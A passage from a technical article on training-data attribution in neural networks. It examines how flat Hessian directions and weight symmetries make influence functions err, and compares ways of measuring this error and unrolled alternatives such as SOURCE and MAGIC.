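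*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) describes two more symmetries of this kind. A classifier's softmax function turns class scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Batch normalisation divides a unit's input by its standard deviation over the batch, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive constant does not change the unit's output during training. The argument works only if the measured quantity has the same symmetry. With softmax, for example, it applies to a class probability but not to a class's raw score, which changes when the same number is added to every score.

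Under gradient flow, the response has no component along these directions. In the ab model, this is because the flow conserves a² − b², so removing an example can't change that quantity. Kunin and colleagues derive a conserved quantity of this kind for each of the three symmetries.

Finite steps partly break this. For a rectified linear unit, let D be the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, Kunin and colleagues obtain

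D(t) = e^(−2λt)·D(0) + η·∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ))·(|g_in|² − |g_out|²) dτ,

where g_in and g_out are the gradients with respect to the incoming and outgoing weights. The formula closely matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier that they trained with a learning rate of 0.1.

Only the second term depends on the data. Weight decay shrinks D at the same rate whichever examples are present, so by itself it produces no response along the symmetry. The finite step size produces a response roughly proportional to η. The common shift in class scores is an exception, because the gradients of the class biases sum to zero at every step, whatever the step size. Removing an example therefore can't change the sum of those biases.

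The effect of finite steps isn't always small. Gradient descent with step size η often raises the largest curvature to about 2/η, where each step overshoots and the weights start to oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that in a model with output uv, these oscillations push u² and v² towards each other. In all three of the paper's runs, u² − v² ended at the largest value that a curvature of 2/η allows.

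That final value depends on the data. Suppose the ab model has targets 0 and 2 and a learning rate of 0.95, and training ends with the curvature at exactly 2/η. The weights are then about (1.18, 0.85). Down-weighting the example with target 0 raises the best output to 1/(1 − ε). It also makes the loss shallower, so a² + b² can grow by the same factor before reaching the curvature limit. Both weights grow in proportion, which gives a response of (0.59, 0.43), but the pseudo-inverse gives (0.40, 0.56). The two responses differ only along the symmetry and both raise the output at rate 1, so the influence function correctly predicts the change in the output but not the change in the weights.

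### Directions that only the data leave flat

Other directions are flat because no training example constrains them. To see when they matter, split the gradient of the output on a query q into a combination of the training gradients and a remainder u:

∇f_q = c₁·∇f₁ + … + c_N·∇f_N + u,

where u is perpendicular to every ∇f_i. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, u is the flat part of the query's gradient, and the error in the predicted output is (1/N)·u·r_NS. If q is itself a training example, then u = 0 and this error vanishes. A query is unfamiliar in the relevant sense if u is long. When the training gradients are linearly independent, inner products of gradients are enough to compute its squared length:

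‖u‖² = ∇f_q·∇f_q − k_qᵀK⁻¹k_q.

Here K contains the inner products between training gradients, and k_q contains those between the query's gradient and each training gradient.

u is usually short for queries similar to the training data. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points in the plane. They moved its weights in a random combination of the 500 directions with the least curvature. The move was about 10 units long, half the length of the weight vector, but it didn't change the label the classifier gave to any point. A move of only 0.1 along the three most curved directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

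They conclude that directions the data don't determine contain no additional information about the function. Their theorem supports this only for predictions on the training inputs of linear and generalised linear models. For other inputs, they rely on experiments. Unchanged labels are also a weaker result than unchanged outputs, because attribution usually measures the loss or a class score, and these can change a good deal before the label does. On UCI Concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues examined the query gradients directly and found only a tiny part of them in the null space.

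### Unfamiliar inputs

Belrose and Scherlis found about 3,000 directions in which changes to the initial weights survive training almost unchanged. They also tested their digit classifier on inputs much further from the training data.

To find out whether these directions affect the network's behaviour, they shifted the final weights by one unit along each singular direction in turn. They then measured how far the predicted class probabilities moved, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, on three sets of images:

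- Held-out digits: shifts along the 3,000 directions had almost no effect, while shifts along the other directions had a clear one.
- White noise: shifts along the 3,000 directions had about as much effect as shifts along the others.
- Digits with inverted pixels: the 3,000 directions again had a clear effect, no longer far below that of the others.

A second test used an untrained network with random weights and the matrix of derivatives of its log-probabilities on a whole set of images with respect to those weights. For the held-out digits, 597 singular values of this matrix were extremely small, compared with 65 for white noise. The corresponding 597 directions overlapped strongly with the directions that training leaves unaltered. The directions with the smallest singular values for white noise overlapped with the unaltered directions no more than randomly chosen ones would. Since 597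 is much less than 3,000, most of the unaltered directions probably have a weak but nonzero effect on the log-probabilities for the digits.

The images largely determine which directions training leaves unaltered. Runs from different initial weights had similar sets of unaltered directions, and so did a run with shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise, very few singular values were close to one. They also computed the singular values for a larger network of 61,706 parameters, and most were near one, as in the small network. Finding the matching directions would have taken too much computation, so they ran their output tests only on the small network.

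The experiments show that a query far from the training data can have a gradient with a large component along directions that are nearly flat on familiar images. But the experiments shifted the network's parameters and never changed the weight of a training example, so they do not show whether removing an example moves the parameters along those directions.

The missing part does not always change an attribution. Suppose that one pixel is blank in every training image. Every training example then has a zero gradient for the weights from that pixel, at every step. Without weight decay, any change to their initial values persists to the end of training and affects the output on an inverted image, where the pixel is fully lit. This matches what Belrose and Scherlis observed. But removing any training image still leaves those weights at their initial values, so the flat component along them is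 zero and the influence function makes no error. If only one training image lights the pixel, that image moves its weights. They are then curved directions that become flat when the image is removed, so the error comes from lost curvature, as with examples A and B.

Some flat directions behave differently. In the model with outputs x and x(1 + y), the second example moved y during training, and deleting it changed the final y by 0.247. That change would affect any query whose output depends on y. Finding out how often real networks resemble this model rather than the blank pixel would require retraining without chosen examples, over many seeds, and comparing the changes on unfamiliar queries with the predictions. None of the studies described so far does this.

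*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2026) gives a further reason to be careful with unfamiliar queries. Park et al. computed the Hessian of the loss on single images with respect to the weights, using image classifiers for four datasets. Its trace and largest eigenvalue were both higher for somewhat unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and higher still for very unfamiliar ones. Longer output gradients would produce this pattern, and a longer gradient scales up any error. Less confident predictions would also produce it, because they increase the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The measurements don't separate flat directions from curved ones, so the share of the gradient that lies in flat directions could stay the same.

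Huang and colleagues provide newer evidence that networks can behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on others. They trained small recurrent networks to store three bits, then moved the weights a long way along flat directions, correcting the outputs after each step. The resulting networks still solved the task, but one steered towards different internal representations recovered less well from disturbances to its hidden state. Another, steered towards different dynamics, lost the stored bits over long periods without input. Here too, the researchers chose how to move the weights.

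### Weights and internal activations

Someone studying how a network works may want to know which examples gave rise to a particular weight or hidden activation, rather than an output. There is no reason to expect the gradient of such a measurement to lie near the span of the training gradients, even if the input is a training example.

When the measurement is a single weight, its gradient has a 1 in that weight's position and zeros elsewhere, so the error is that weight's entry in r_NS divided by N. Averaged over all the weights, the share of this gradient's squared length that lies in flat directions equals the share of dimensions that are flat, which is at least 79% for the Gauss-Newton matrix of the smallest Concrete network. The same network's query gradients lie almost entirely in curved directions, so accurate attributions for its outputs are no evidence that attributions for its weights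 are accurate.

Symmetries also affect these measurements. If a is the weight into a hidden unit and the input is 1, the unit's activation in the ab model is a. In the example with a learning rate of 0.95, the influence function predicts that this activation rises at a rate of 0.40, but the actual rate is 0.59. Measuring the unit's contribution to the output, ab, avoids this problem because the symmetry leaves ab unchanged.

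Activations can be very sensitive to movement along flat directions. Huang and colleagues searched for weights that kept the outputs of an image classifier, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, nearly the same on 512 photographs while changing its internal representations as much as possible. The search moved the weight vector by only 1.3% of its length. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which the search did not use, fell by less than 1%.

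They compared the networks' representations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their activations. By this measure, the new network resembled the original less than an untrained network did. Its predictions were nearly the same as the original's, so comparing only outputs would have missed most of the change.

This is an extreme case because the search looked for flat directions with a large effect on the representations. Removing an example instead moves the weights wherever its gradients push them. In the recurrent networks, undirected movement along flat directions also changed the representations, by about as much as two independently trained networks differ, but the weights had to move further than in the steered search. These experiments test how sensitive activations are, but not how accurately influence functions attribute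 them to training examples.

### Fine-tuning can turn flat directions into curved ones

A flat component that has no effect on any relevant output can still matter later. Suppose that fine-tuning continues from the trained weights on new data, with loss L₂ and Hessian H₂. Example k is not in the new data, so it gives no further push, and under gradient flow the response follows

dr/dt = −H₂(θ)·r,

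starting from the response that the first stage left. If fine-tuning reaches a minimum of L₂ for every small ε, differentiating ∇L₂(θ(ε)) = 0 gives H₂·r = 0. All of the remaining response to the original training data then lies in the flat directions of the fine-tuning loss. If H₂ had no flat directions, this response would be zero and fine-tuning would have erased the first-order effect of example k.

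The old flat directions need not be flat for L₂. In the two-weight illustration, let the first stage start at x = 2, and then fine-tune on

L₂ = ½(x + y − c)²,

where c is a constant. Gradient flow moves x and y by equal amounts, so x − y stays fixed while x + y converges to c. The response does the same: r_x − r_y keeps its value, and r_x + r_y goes to zero.

| | After the first stage | After fine-tuning |
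|---|---|---|
| True response | (0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| Starting from the influence function | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) |

Suppose we measure x. After the first stage, the influence function is exactly right, because x does not depend on the flat direction y. After fine-tuning, carrying the influence function forward gives +0.25, but the true value is −0.25, because fine-tuning has turned part of the displacement in y into a displacement in x. If the first stage had started at x = 4, the true value would be −1.75. The true response in x becomes negative after 0.55 units of time, so the sign doesn't depend on full convergence.

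Fine-tuning can also remove the error. With L₂ = ½(y − c)², the displacement in y decays to zero while the displacement in x stays at 0.5, so the response ends at (0.5, 0), which matches the influence function. Whether fine-tuning increases or reduces the error therefore depends on whether the curved directions of its loss mix the old flat directions with the old curved ones.

Even a shift in the weights along a symmetry can affect a short fine-tuning run. The ab model has the same output at (1, 1) and (2, ½), but gradient flow moves that output towards a new target at a rate proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). If removing an example shifts the weights along the symmetry, as it can when training steps are large, it changes how far the output moves before fine-tuning stops.

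The response recursion of Mlodozeniec and colleagues supports this argument because it also applies when the loss changes partway through training, but they did not test it on fine-tuning. The closest experiments apply SOURCE to training in several stages. A direct test would measure the flat component before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts the effect of a pretraining example afterwards.

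## How is the size of the flat component measured?

For a run that has converged, the influence function's error is (1/N)·∇m·r_NS. Only the flat part of the query gradient, written ∇m_NS here, contributes to this inner product, so the error cannot exceed

(1/N)·|∇m_NS|·|r_NS|.

Measuring |r_NS| requires tracking the effect of example k through all of training. Measuring |∇m_NS| requires only the final weights and the training data, so it takes much less computation, and published checks mostly measure this quantity. However, |∇m_NS| alone does not bound the error, because r_NS can have any length.

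### Direct measurement on a small network

The inputs are the training code with its random seed, an example to down-weight, a measurement, and a cutoff below which a curvature counts as flat.

1. Train the network while carrying r along, starting from r = 0. At each step, update r with a Jacobian-vector product, which gives the derivative of the optimiser's update in the direction r.
2. At the final weights, compute the full Hessian and its eigenvectors.
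3. Add up the parts of r along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smaller in size than the cutoff. The sum is r_NS.
4. Report |r_NS|/|r| and the share of the predicted change that comes from the flat part, (∇m·r_NS)/(∇m·r).

The flat component's share of the response's length can be very different from its share of the predicted change. In the two-weight illustration with the start at x = 2, the response is (0.5, 1), so the flat component's length is 89% of the response's. It supplies only 2% of the predicted change when ∇m = (1, 0.01), but 200% when ∇m = (1, −1), because the curved and flat contributions are then 0.5 and −1. When the contributions have opposite signs, reporting both is clearer than reporting a percentage.

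The difference r − r_IF can be computed without the eigenvectors, but it includes both the flat component and any difference in curved directions where the response has not yet settled. With the eigenvectors, you can compare r and r_IF direction by direction and report the unsettled part separately.

Each tracked example adds roughly one Hessian-vector product per training step, which takes about as much compute as a gradient. Tracking all 1,030 Concrete examples would take at least as much compute as a thousand more training runs, so it makes sense to track a sample.

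Step 2 limits the size of the network that can be measured. Huang and colleagues report that the full eigendecomposition took 85 megabytes and 10 seconds on eight processor threads for their recurrent network of 4,611 parameters. For their vision transformer of 22 million parameters, the Hessian alone would fill 1.9 petabytes, and assembling it would take months of GPU time. The smallest Concrete network, with 4,801 parameters, is easily small enough for the full eigendecomposition. So is the 4,810-parameter network for which Belrose and Scherlis differentiated the final weights with respect to all the initial ones.

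The result can mislead in several ways:

- It belongs to one seed. The flat component can change in size and sign between seeds, so a single run does not give its average effect.
- If the run passed close to a saddle, r can be too long to predict the effect of deletion. Retraining with the same seed and a small ε, then dividing the change in the weights by ε, checks the derivative. Retraining with ε = 1/N checks the extrapolation.
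- If there are many eigenvalues on both sides of the cutoff, a small change in the cutoff moves a lot of r from one part to the other. When there is a clear gap, rounding errors may scramble the individual flat eigenvectors, but they barely change the space these span, and the projection needs only that space.

### The share of the query gradient

The cheaper measurement uses the same eigenvectors but no unrolling.

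1. Compute ∇m at the final weights.
2. Project it onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are larger in size than the cutoff.
3. Divide the length of the projection by |∇m| to get the curved share, c.

The flat share is then √(1 − c²), because the two parts are perpendicular. One eigendecomposition serves every query and every training example.

A curved share near 1 is easy to overinterpret. The flat share is still 0.14 at c = 0.99 and 0.045 at c = 0.999. If the flat share is 0.14 and the flat part of the response is seven times as long as the curved part, the flat part could contribute as much to the predicted change as the curved part can. For a network that fits its training data exactly, r_IF is zero, and even a tiny flat share accounts for the whole first-order effect.

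### The check on the Concrete data

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested on UCI Concrete whether influence functions can replace the unrolled response. At successive points in training, they correlated the changes in measurements predicted by unrolled differentiation with those predicted by influence functions. The correlation rose to about 90% late in training. It was higher for smaller step sizes, as expected from Theorem 2, since SGD follows gradient flow more closely when its steps are smaller.

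They also plotted the curved share of ∇m over training. The gradient lay almost entirely in the column space of the Hessian, with only a tiny part in the null space. They conclude that the flat component of the response barely contributes to the predicted changes for the tasks they tested.

The correlation supports this less than it might seem. Suppose the unrolled prediction equals the influence function's prediction plus a missing part that is uncorrelated with it. A correlation of 0.9 then means the missing part's standard deviation across examples is √(1/0.9² − 1), or about 48%, of that of the influence function's predictions. Finite step sizes explain some of this, since smaller steps raised the correlation. Curved directions in which training had not converged probably explain some more. The rest could come from flat directions, but the correlation doesn't show how much each of the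 three contributes.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If the flat component doubled the effect of every example, the two sets of predictions would still correlate perfectly, even though the influence function would be wrong by a factor of two. The comparison is between two derivatives, so it also doesn't measure the errors they share, such as the lost curvature that made both fail for example B.

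The second plot shows the query gradient, which is not enough to support a conclusion about the response. A small ∇m_NS makes the error small only if r_NS is not much longer than the curved part, and Theorem 2 allows r_NS to be any vector in the null space. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had already computed the unrolled response for the first plot, and projecting it onto the same directions would have shown whether this condition holds for this network.

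The measured flat share also depends on the choice of queries. The queries here are concrete mixes from the same dataset, described by the same eight numbers, so their gradients should lie close to combinations of the training gradients, and we would expect a small flat share. That expectation doesn't extend to a mix with unusual proportions.

In the same paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tried to predict how removing data changes a measurement's variance across seeds, as well as its average. Every method they tested fell short on variance except unrolled differentiation. So the unrolled response contains something useful that r_IF does not, although this could come from the unsettled part as well as the flat component.

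The experiment provides fairly good evidence that influence functions rank average effects well for familiar queries on this dataset, but it does not show how large r_NS is.

### Where the cutoff goes

Whether a direction belongs to the null space in this experiment also depends on a threshold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues include the weight decay of 10⁻⁵ in the Hessian, so a direction with no curvature in the data loss still has a curvature of 10⁻⁵. It counts as flat only if this is below the solver's cutoff of 10⁻⁴ times the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is less than 0.1, even directions with no curvature in the data loss count as curved.

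They also use EK-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian that treats each layer separately. The cutoff is then relative to each layer's largest eigenvalue, so the same curvature can count as flat in one layer and curved in another.

A made-up network with five weights illustrates how much this matters. The table lists the eigenvalues of its Hessian and the components of ∇m and r along each eigenvector.

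| Eigenvalue | Part of ∇m | Part of r | Contribution to ∇m·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The query gradient has length 10, and the predicted change before division by N is also 10. The next table splits both at four cutoffs, each relative to the largest eigenvalue.

| Relative cutoff | Flat directions | Curved share of ∇m | Flat share of ∇m | Flat share of the predicted change |
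|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.990 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 0.943 | 0.33 | 80% |

At a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, the curved share of the query gradient is 0.99, yet half of the predicted change comes from flat directions because the response is large there. A plot of the curved share alone would not show this contribution.

With a cutoff of 10⁻⁷, the flat component disappears by definition, but the influence function is still wrong. In the last direction, it now gives the response after training has converged, which would take far longer than a run like those on the Concrete data.

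Training length is therefore a better basis for the cutoff than numerical precision. For the Concrete runs, it puts the cutoff near 0.006, though this is not a sharp boundary. In a direction with a curvature of 0.005, 44% of an early displacement remains at the end of the run, so the direction is neither flat nor settled. It is safest to report the flat share of the predicted change at a range of cutoffs. If the share hardly changes across two or three orders of magnitude, the choice of cutoff doesn't matter.

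You can also test a cutoff by moving the weights. Huang and colleagues used relative cutoffs between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, depending on the experiment. In one test on a recurrent network, they varied the cutoff while steering the weights towards different internal representations. At 10⁻⁷, the task loss stayed close to its starting value while the representations changed steadily. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the representations changed faster, but the loss was clearly higher. At 10⁻⁹ nothing moved, and with no cutoff the network stopped working within a few dozen steps. These runs followed long paths through weight space, whereas the relevant test for attribution is to move the weights by r_NS/N and check that the training outputs stay the same.

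The measured size depends on the choice of matrix as well as the cutoff. In every trained recurrent network examined, the Hessian of the task loss had several hundred negative eigenvalues out of 4,611. A solver set to find the smallest eigenvalues of such a matrix returns the directions of most negative curvature, not the flattest ones. Sorting eigenvalues by absolute value avoids this, as does using the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs.

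### Removing the most curved directions

A network with millions of weights has too many eigenvectors to compute, so it is easier to find the few most curved directions and treat the rest as flat. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) does this with the Lanczos iteration. The method takes the trained network, its training data and the number n of directions to remove.

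1. Start from a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian again and again, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. After n steps, find the eigenvectors of a small n × n matrix that the iteration produces. They give estimates of the n eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues.
3. For each query, compute the gradient of the prediction and subtract its parts along these n eigenvectors.
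4. The length of what remains is the score. Dividing it by the length of the gradient gives an estimate of the flat share.

Madras and colleagues wanted to detect predictions that the training data do not determine. They prove that if you perturb the weights at random within the remaining directions, the standard deviation of the prediction is, to first order, proportional to the score. To test this, they trained twenty networks from different seeds on each of four small datasets and compared each test input's average score with the spread of its twenty predictions. The correlations were 0.87 on wine quality, 0.76 on both Boston housing and abalone, and 0.50 on diabetes, where the predictions were much noisier.

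This is good evidence that predictions vary across seeds for queries whose gradients have a large flat part, but it doesn't show how deleting examples affects those predictions. In the linear regression with two examples at the same input, the prediction for the query (2, −1) depended entirely on the starting weights, yet removing an example did not change it.

The main weakness of this method is that the score depends on n, the number of directions subtracted. If n is too small, the remainder still includes curved directions and the score is too high, while too large an n also removes flat directions and makes the score too low. In a toy regression with one input, two eigenvectors were enough to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUC above 90% (50% is chance). Results were best with ten eigenvectors and got worse with more.

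Ten eigenvectors can rank queries, but they are too few to measure the flat share. For the smallest Concrete network, G can have up to 1,030 curved directions. Removing ten of them leaves 4,791 directions, of which up to 1,020 may be curved.

Madras and colleagues name memory as the main constraint, because all n eigenvectors have to be stored. A thousand eigenvectors of a network with 28 million weights take 112 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Each step of the iteration needs only the last three vectors, but if you discard the earlier ones, rounding errors soon make the new vectors far from perpendicular to them.

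In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) avoid this problem by storing a compressed version, or sketch, of each vector. They use G instead of the Hessian.

1. Run the cheap version of the iteration, which keeps three vectors.
2. Multiply each vector by the same random matrix, which maps it to a much shorter one while approximately preserving lengths and angles. Store only the short vector.
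3. At the end, make the short vectors perpendicular to each other.
4. Compress each query gradient with the same matrix and project it onto the short vectors.

Orthogonalising the compressed vectors provably gives nearly the same answer as compressing the orthogonalised ones. For a query gradient of length 1, the estimated length of the curved part is, with high probability, within ε of the true length. Memory falls from n·P numbers, where P is the number of weights, to about n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.4 gigabytes instead of 112.

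They aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs, a task in which a higher n made up for the noise from compression. Measuring a small flat share is harder. If the true curved share is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the estimate can fall between 0.98 and 1, so the flat share could come out anywhere from 0 to 0.2. At ε = 0.01, the memory needed is already 40 gigabytes before the logarithmic factors.

The basic Lanczos iteration has run on much larger networks. Miani and colleagues used it on a residual image classifier, and Granziol and Juarev used it on networks with up to 100 billion parameters, but the second pair were estimating the distribution of eigenvalues and ran only 10 to 20 steps. Storing twenty vectors at that size in 32-bit arithmetic would take 8 terabytes, and using them would remove only twenty directions.

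### Solving for the flat part

The flat part of ∇m can also be measured without computing eigenvectors. It is the part that the Hessian H cannot produce as an output, so it is what remains after subtracting from ∇m the closest vector of the form Hx. The inputs are ∇m and a routine for multiplying vectors by H.

1. Find the vector v that makes H·v as close as possible to ∇m. An iterative solver does this with one or two Hessian-vector products per step. MINRES, for example, can handle negative eigenvalues.
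2. Compute the residual ∇m − H·v. At the best v, this is ∇m_NS.
3. Divide its length by |∇m|.

The solution v is H⁺·∇m, plus at most a flat vector, which H maps to zero. The same v gives the influence scores, since ∇m·H⁺·∇ℓ_k = v·∇ℓ_k whenever ∇ℓ_k has no flat part. Anyone who computes scores this way can therefore get the flat share of the query with one more product, H·v.

With damping, even that product is unnecessary. If (H + λI)·v = ∇m, then

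∇m − H·v = λ·v.

The length of λ·v divided by the length of ∇m measures the flat share with a gradual cutoff. Each component of ∇m is weighted by λ/(κ + λ), where κ is the curvature in that component's direction. The weight is 1 for a flat direction, ½ at κ = λ and almost 0 for a strongly curved direction. In the five-weight example, damping of 0.001 gives a flat share of 0.14, the same as the hard cutoff at 0.001. This measurement requires v to solve the equation with the actual matrix. If v is computed with EK-FAC, λ·v describes the flat directions of the EK-FAC approximation.

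Huang and colleagues apply this soft projection to their vision transformer of 22 million parameters, using G for the outputs on 512 images and solving with conjugate gradients. One product takes about a second on a large GPU. They project the gradient of a measure of how much the network's internal representations have changed. This is also a measurement gradient, but they use it to choose a direction in which to move the weights and do not report its flat share.

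They also compute some of the flattest directions explicitly, 64 at a time. This is enough to choose a direction in which to move the parameters, but not to measure the flat component's share, because at least 21.4 million of the transformer's directions are flat for G with 1,000 outputs for each of 512 images.

The usual mistake is to stop the solver too early. Iterative solvers remove strongly curved components first, so an unfinished residual still contains weakly curved ones and the estimated flat share is too high. For example, after 5,000 steps of LiSSA with σ = 10, 61% of a component with curvature 0.001 remains in the residual. Conjugate gradients converge faster. Their standard error bound guarantees an error of at most 1% within about 265 steps when the damping is 10⁻⁴ of the largest eigenvalue, and within about 8,400 when it is 10⁻⁷. The bound requires a positive definite matrix,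 which is another reason to use G. Estimating each product from a different random batch also adds noise that can hide a small residual.

### Alternating projections

For squared error, you could project onto the null space of G in one go by stacking the output gradients of all the training examples as the rows of a matrix J and computing

u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J·u,

where u is the vector to project. JJᵀ has a row for every output of every example, though. With 50,000 examples and ten outputs each, it has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte, as well as being very expensive to invert.

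Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, propose a method that projects without forming such large matrices. As *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains, a vector is in the null space of G if it is in the null space of every batch's Gauss-Newton matrix, so the method can process the batches one at a time.

1. Divide the training data into batches.
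2. Apply the formula above with J restricted to the first batch. With 32 examples and ten outputs, the matrix to invert has only 320 rows.
3. Take the result and do the same for the next batch, until you have used all of them.
4. Repeat the whole cycle until the vector stops changing.

The projections must be repeated because projecting onto one batch's null space can bring back a part that an earlier projection removed. Suppose there are three weights and two batches of one example each, with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Only the third weight is flat. Starting from (0, 1, 1), the projection for the second example gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and the projection for the first then gives (0, 0.5, 1). Each cycle halves the middle entry and leaves the flat part unchanged, so ten cycles reduce the curved part to about a thousandth of its original size.

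Convergence is slow when two batches contain similar examples. If the angle between two gradients is φ, each cycle multiplies the remaining curved part by cos²φ. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, so each cycle halves the remainder. At 10 degrees, halving it takes about 23 cycles, and at 1 degree nearly 2,300. Putting similar examples in the same batch avoids this. If they are in different batches, stopping early inflates the flat share, as it does with an iterative solver.

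Miani and colleagues project random changes to the weights to produce many versions of a network that agree on the training data, and use these versions to estimate uncertainty. The projection guarantees agreement only to first order in the change. The computation grows linearly with the number of weights and quadratically with the number of outputs, though they add an approximation for generative models that avoids the quadratic growth. The largest networks they report are vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

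This method needs a nonzero null space. If the gradients span the whole weight space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The cycles then shrink every vector towards zero, and the measured size depends on when you stop. Language models may be in this situation because they have so many outputs.

All of these projections need a control, which a few training examples can provide. For squared error, a training example's output gradient lies exactly in the column space of G, so its flat share should be zero. Any flat share the method measures for these examples is error from removing too few directions, stopping too early or rounding. If the measured share is no higher for queries than for training examples, the method hasn't detected a flat part.

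None of these methods requires the vector to be a query gradient. You could carry the response r through training for a few chosen examples, as in the direct measurement, and then project it by solving for its flat part or by alternating projections. This would avoid a full eigendecomposition and allow direct measurement on networks with millions of weights, though each example would need its own unrolled response. The projections have already been run on networks of that size, but only on query-like gradients and random weight changes.

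### A different "null space"

Some papers define "null space" differently. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained two networks with three hidden layers on MNIST for 50 epochs and saved 102 weight vectors in total during training. They call the space these vectors span the training space and everything perpendicular to it the null space.

They then added random noise to the final weights, and noise in their null space raised the test loss more than training-space noise over the same range of sizes. A small step in the null space of the Hessian, by contrast, leaves the training loss unchanged to second order at a minimum. Since 102 vectors span at most 102 dimensions, the space perpendicular to them contains almost all of weight space, including strongly curved directions.

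The two also differ because training can move the weights along a direction that ends up flat. In the model with outputs x and x(1 + y), checkpoints from one run span the whole plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Yet y is flat at the end of training, and the response r has a component along it. Projecting the training space out of r would remove that component and wrongly give a flat part of zero.

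## Which attribution methods include the flat component?

The flat component depends on the course of training, so a formula that uses only the final weights can't recover it. Exact unrolling computes it, and SOURCE approximates it from a few saved checkpoints. Influence functions leave it out, however accurately they handle the curvature. The local Bayesian influence function allows movement along flat directions, but the amount depends on how its sampler works, not on the training run.

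### Exact unrolled differentiation

Forward mode, described earlier, tracks a separate response r for each example or group to be deleted. Reverse mode starts from the measurement and works back to the start of training. One backward pass then scores every training example, but only for one query. For plain SGD the steps are:

1. Set a = ∇m at the final weights.
2. Go back one training step, to the weights θₜ. For each example k in that step's batch, add ηₜ·(N/B)·a·∇ℓ_k(θₜ) to its score.
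3. Replace a with (I − ηₜ·Hₜ)·a, and repeat from step 2 until you reach the initial weights.

The score of example k is then exactly ∇m·r. With each step back, a shrinks in curved directions, so only gradients from late in training count there, but it stays the same in flat directions, where gradients from the whole run count. In the two-weight illustration, where the training loss depends on x but not on y, measuring y gives a = (0, 1) throughout. The pass adds up the slope of ℓ_k along y over the entire run and correctly gives 1 for the start at x = 2 and 4 for the start at x = 4.

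The backward pass needs the weights from every training step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. The REPLAY algorithm, which Logan Engstrom and colleagues published in 2025, stores only a few checkpoints. It rebuilds the weights at any other step by rerunning training from the most recent earlier checkpoint, as *GUILD* (2026) explains. *GUILD* uses REPLAY to score the demonstrations that a policy learns to imitate.

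In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) apply REPLAY to data attribution. They call the result the exact influence function, but in the terms used so far it is the unrolled response, not r_IF. For a run of T steps, memory grows with log T and computation with T·log T. Each query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for their CIFAR-10 classifier. They estimate that influence functions with EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while EK-FAC's stays roughly constant, so a thousand queries with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

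One backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this is because the derivative describes the run on the full dataset and doesn't depend on which subset is removed.

The prediction is useful only if the derivative changes little as the examples lose weight. Ilyas and Engstrom call such training smooth, and note that many standard training routines are not smooth. Changing the architecture or the optimiser settings can make training smoother, but finding the right change can take work. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting weights as the starting point.

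This workaround can remove much of the flat component, because it leaves out the examples' effect on those first steps. In the two-weight illustration, 86% of the flat component builds up in the first half unit of time. If you start the calculation after that, the response along y is 0.14 instead of 1. The smaller value is correct for retraining from the saved weights, but not from the original ones.

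### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into a few segments. Within each segment they treat the learning rate as constant, and assume that the Hessian and the gradient of example k vary randomly around fixed averages, H̄ and ḡ, independently from step to step. If τ is the learning rate times the number of steps in the segment, the response at the end of the segment is

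exp(−τH̄)·r + (I − exp(−τH̄))·H̄⁻¹·ḡ,

where r is the response at its start. (In flat directions, where H̄ has no inverse, the second term is τ·ḡ.) SOURCE starts from r = 0 and applies this formula once per segment.

The formula keeps a flat component because, as in the earlier solution for a fixed Hessian and gradient, old displacements decay in curved directions and persist in flat ones. It also uses the average gradient over a segment, which can have a component along a direction that is flat at the end of training even if the final gradient has none. The finite training time sets the effective damping, so no constant has to be tuned by hand.

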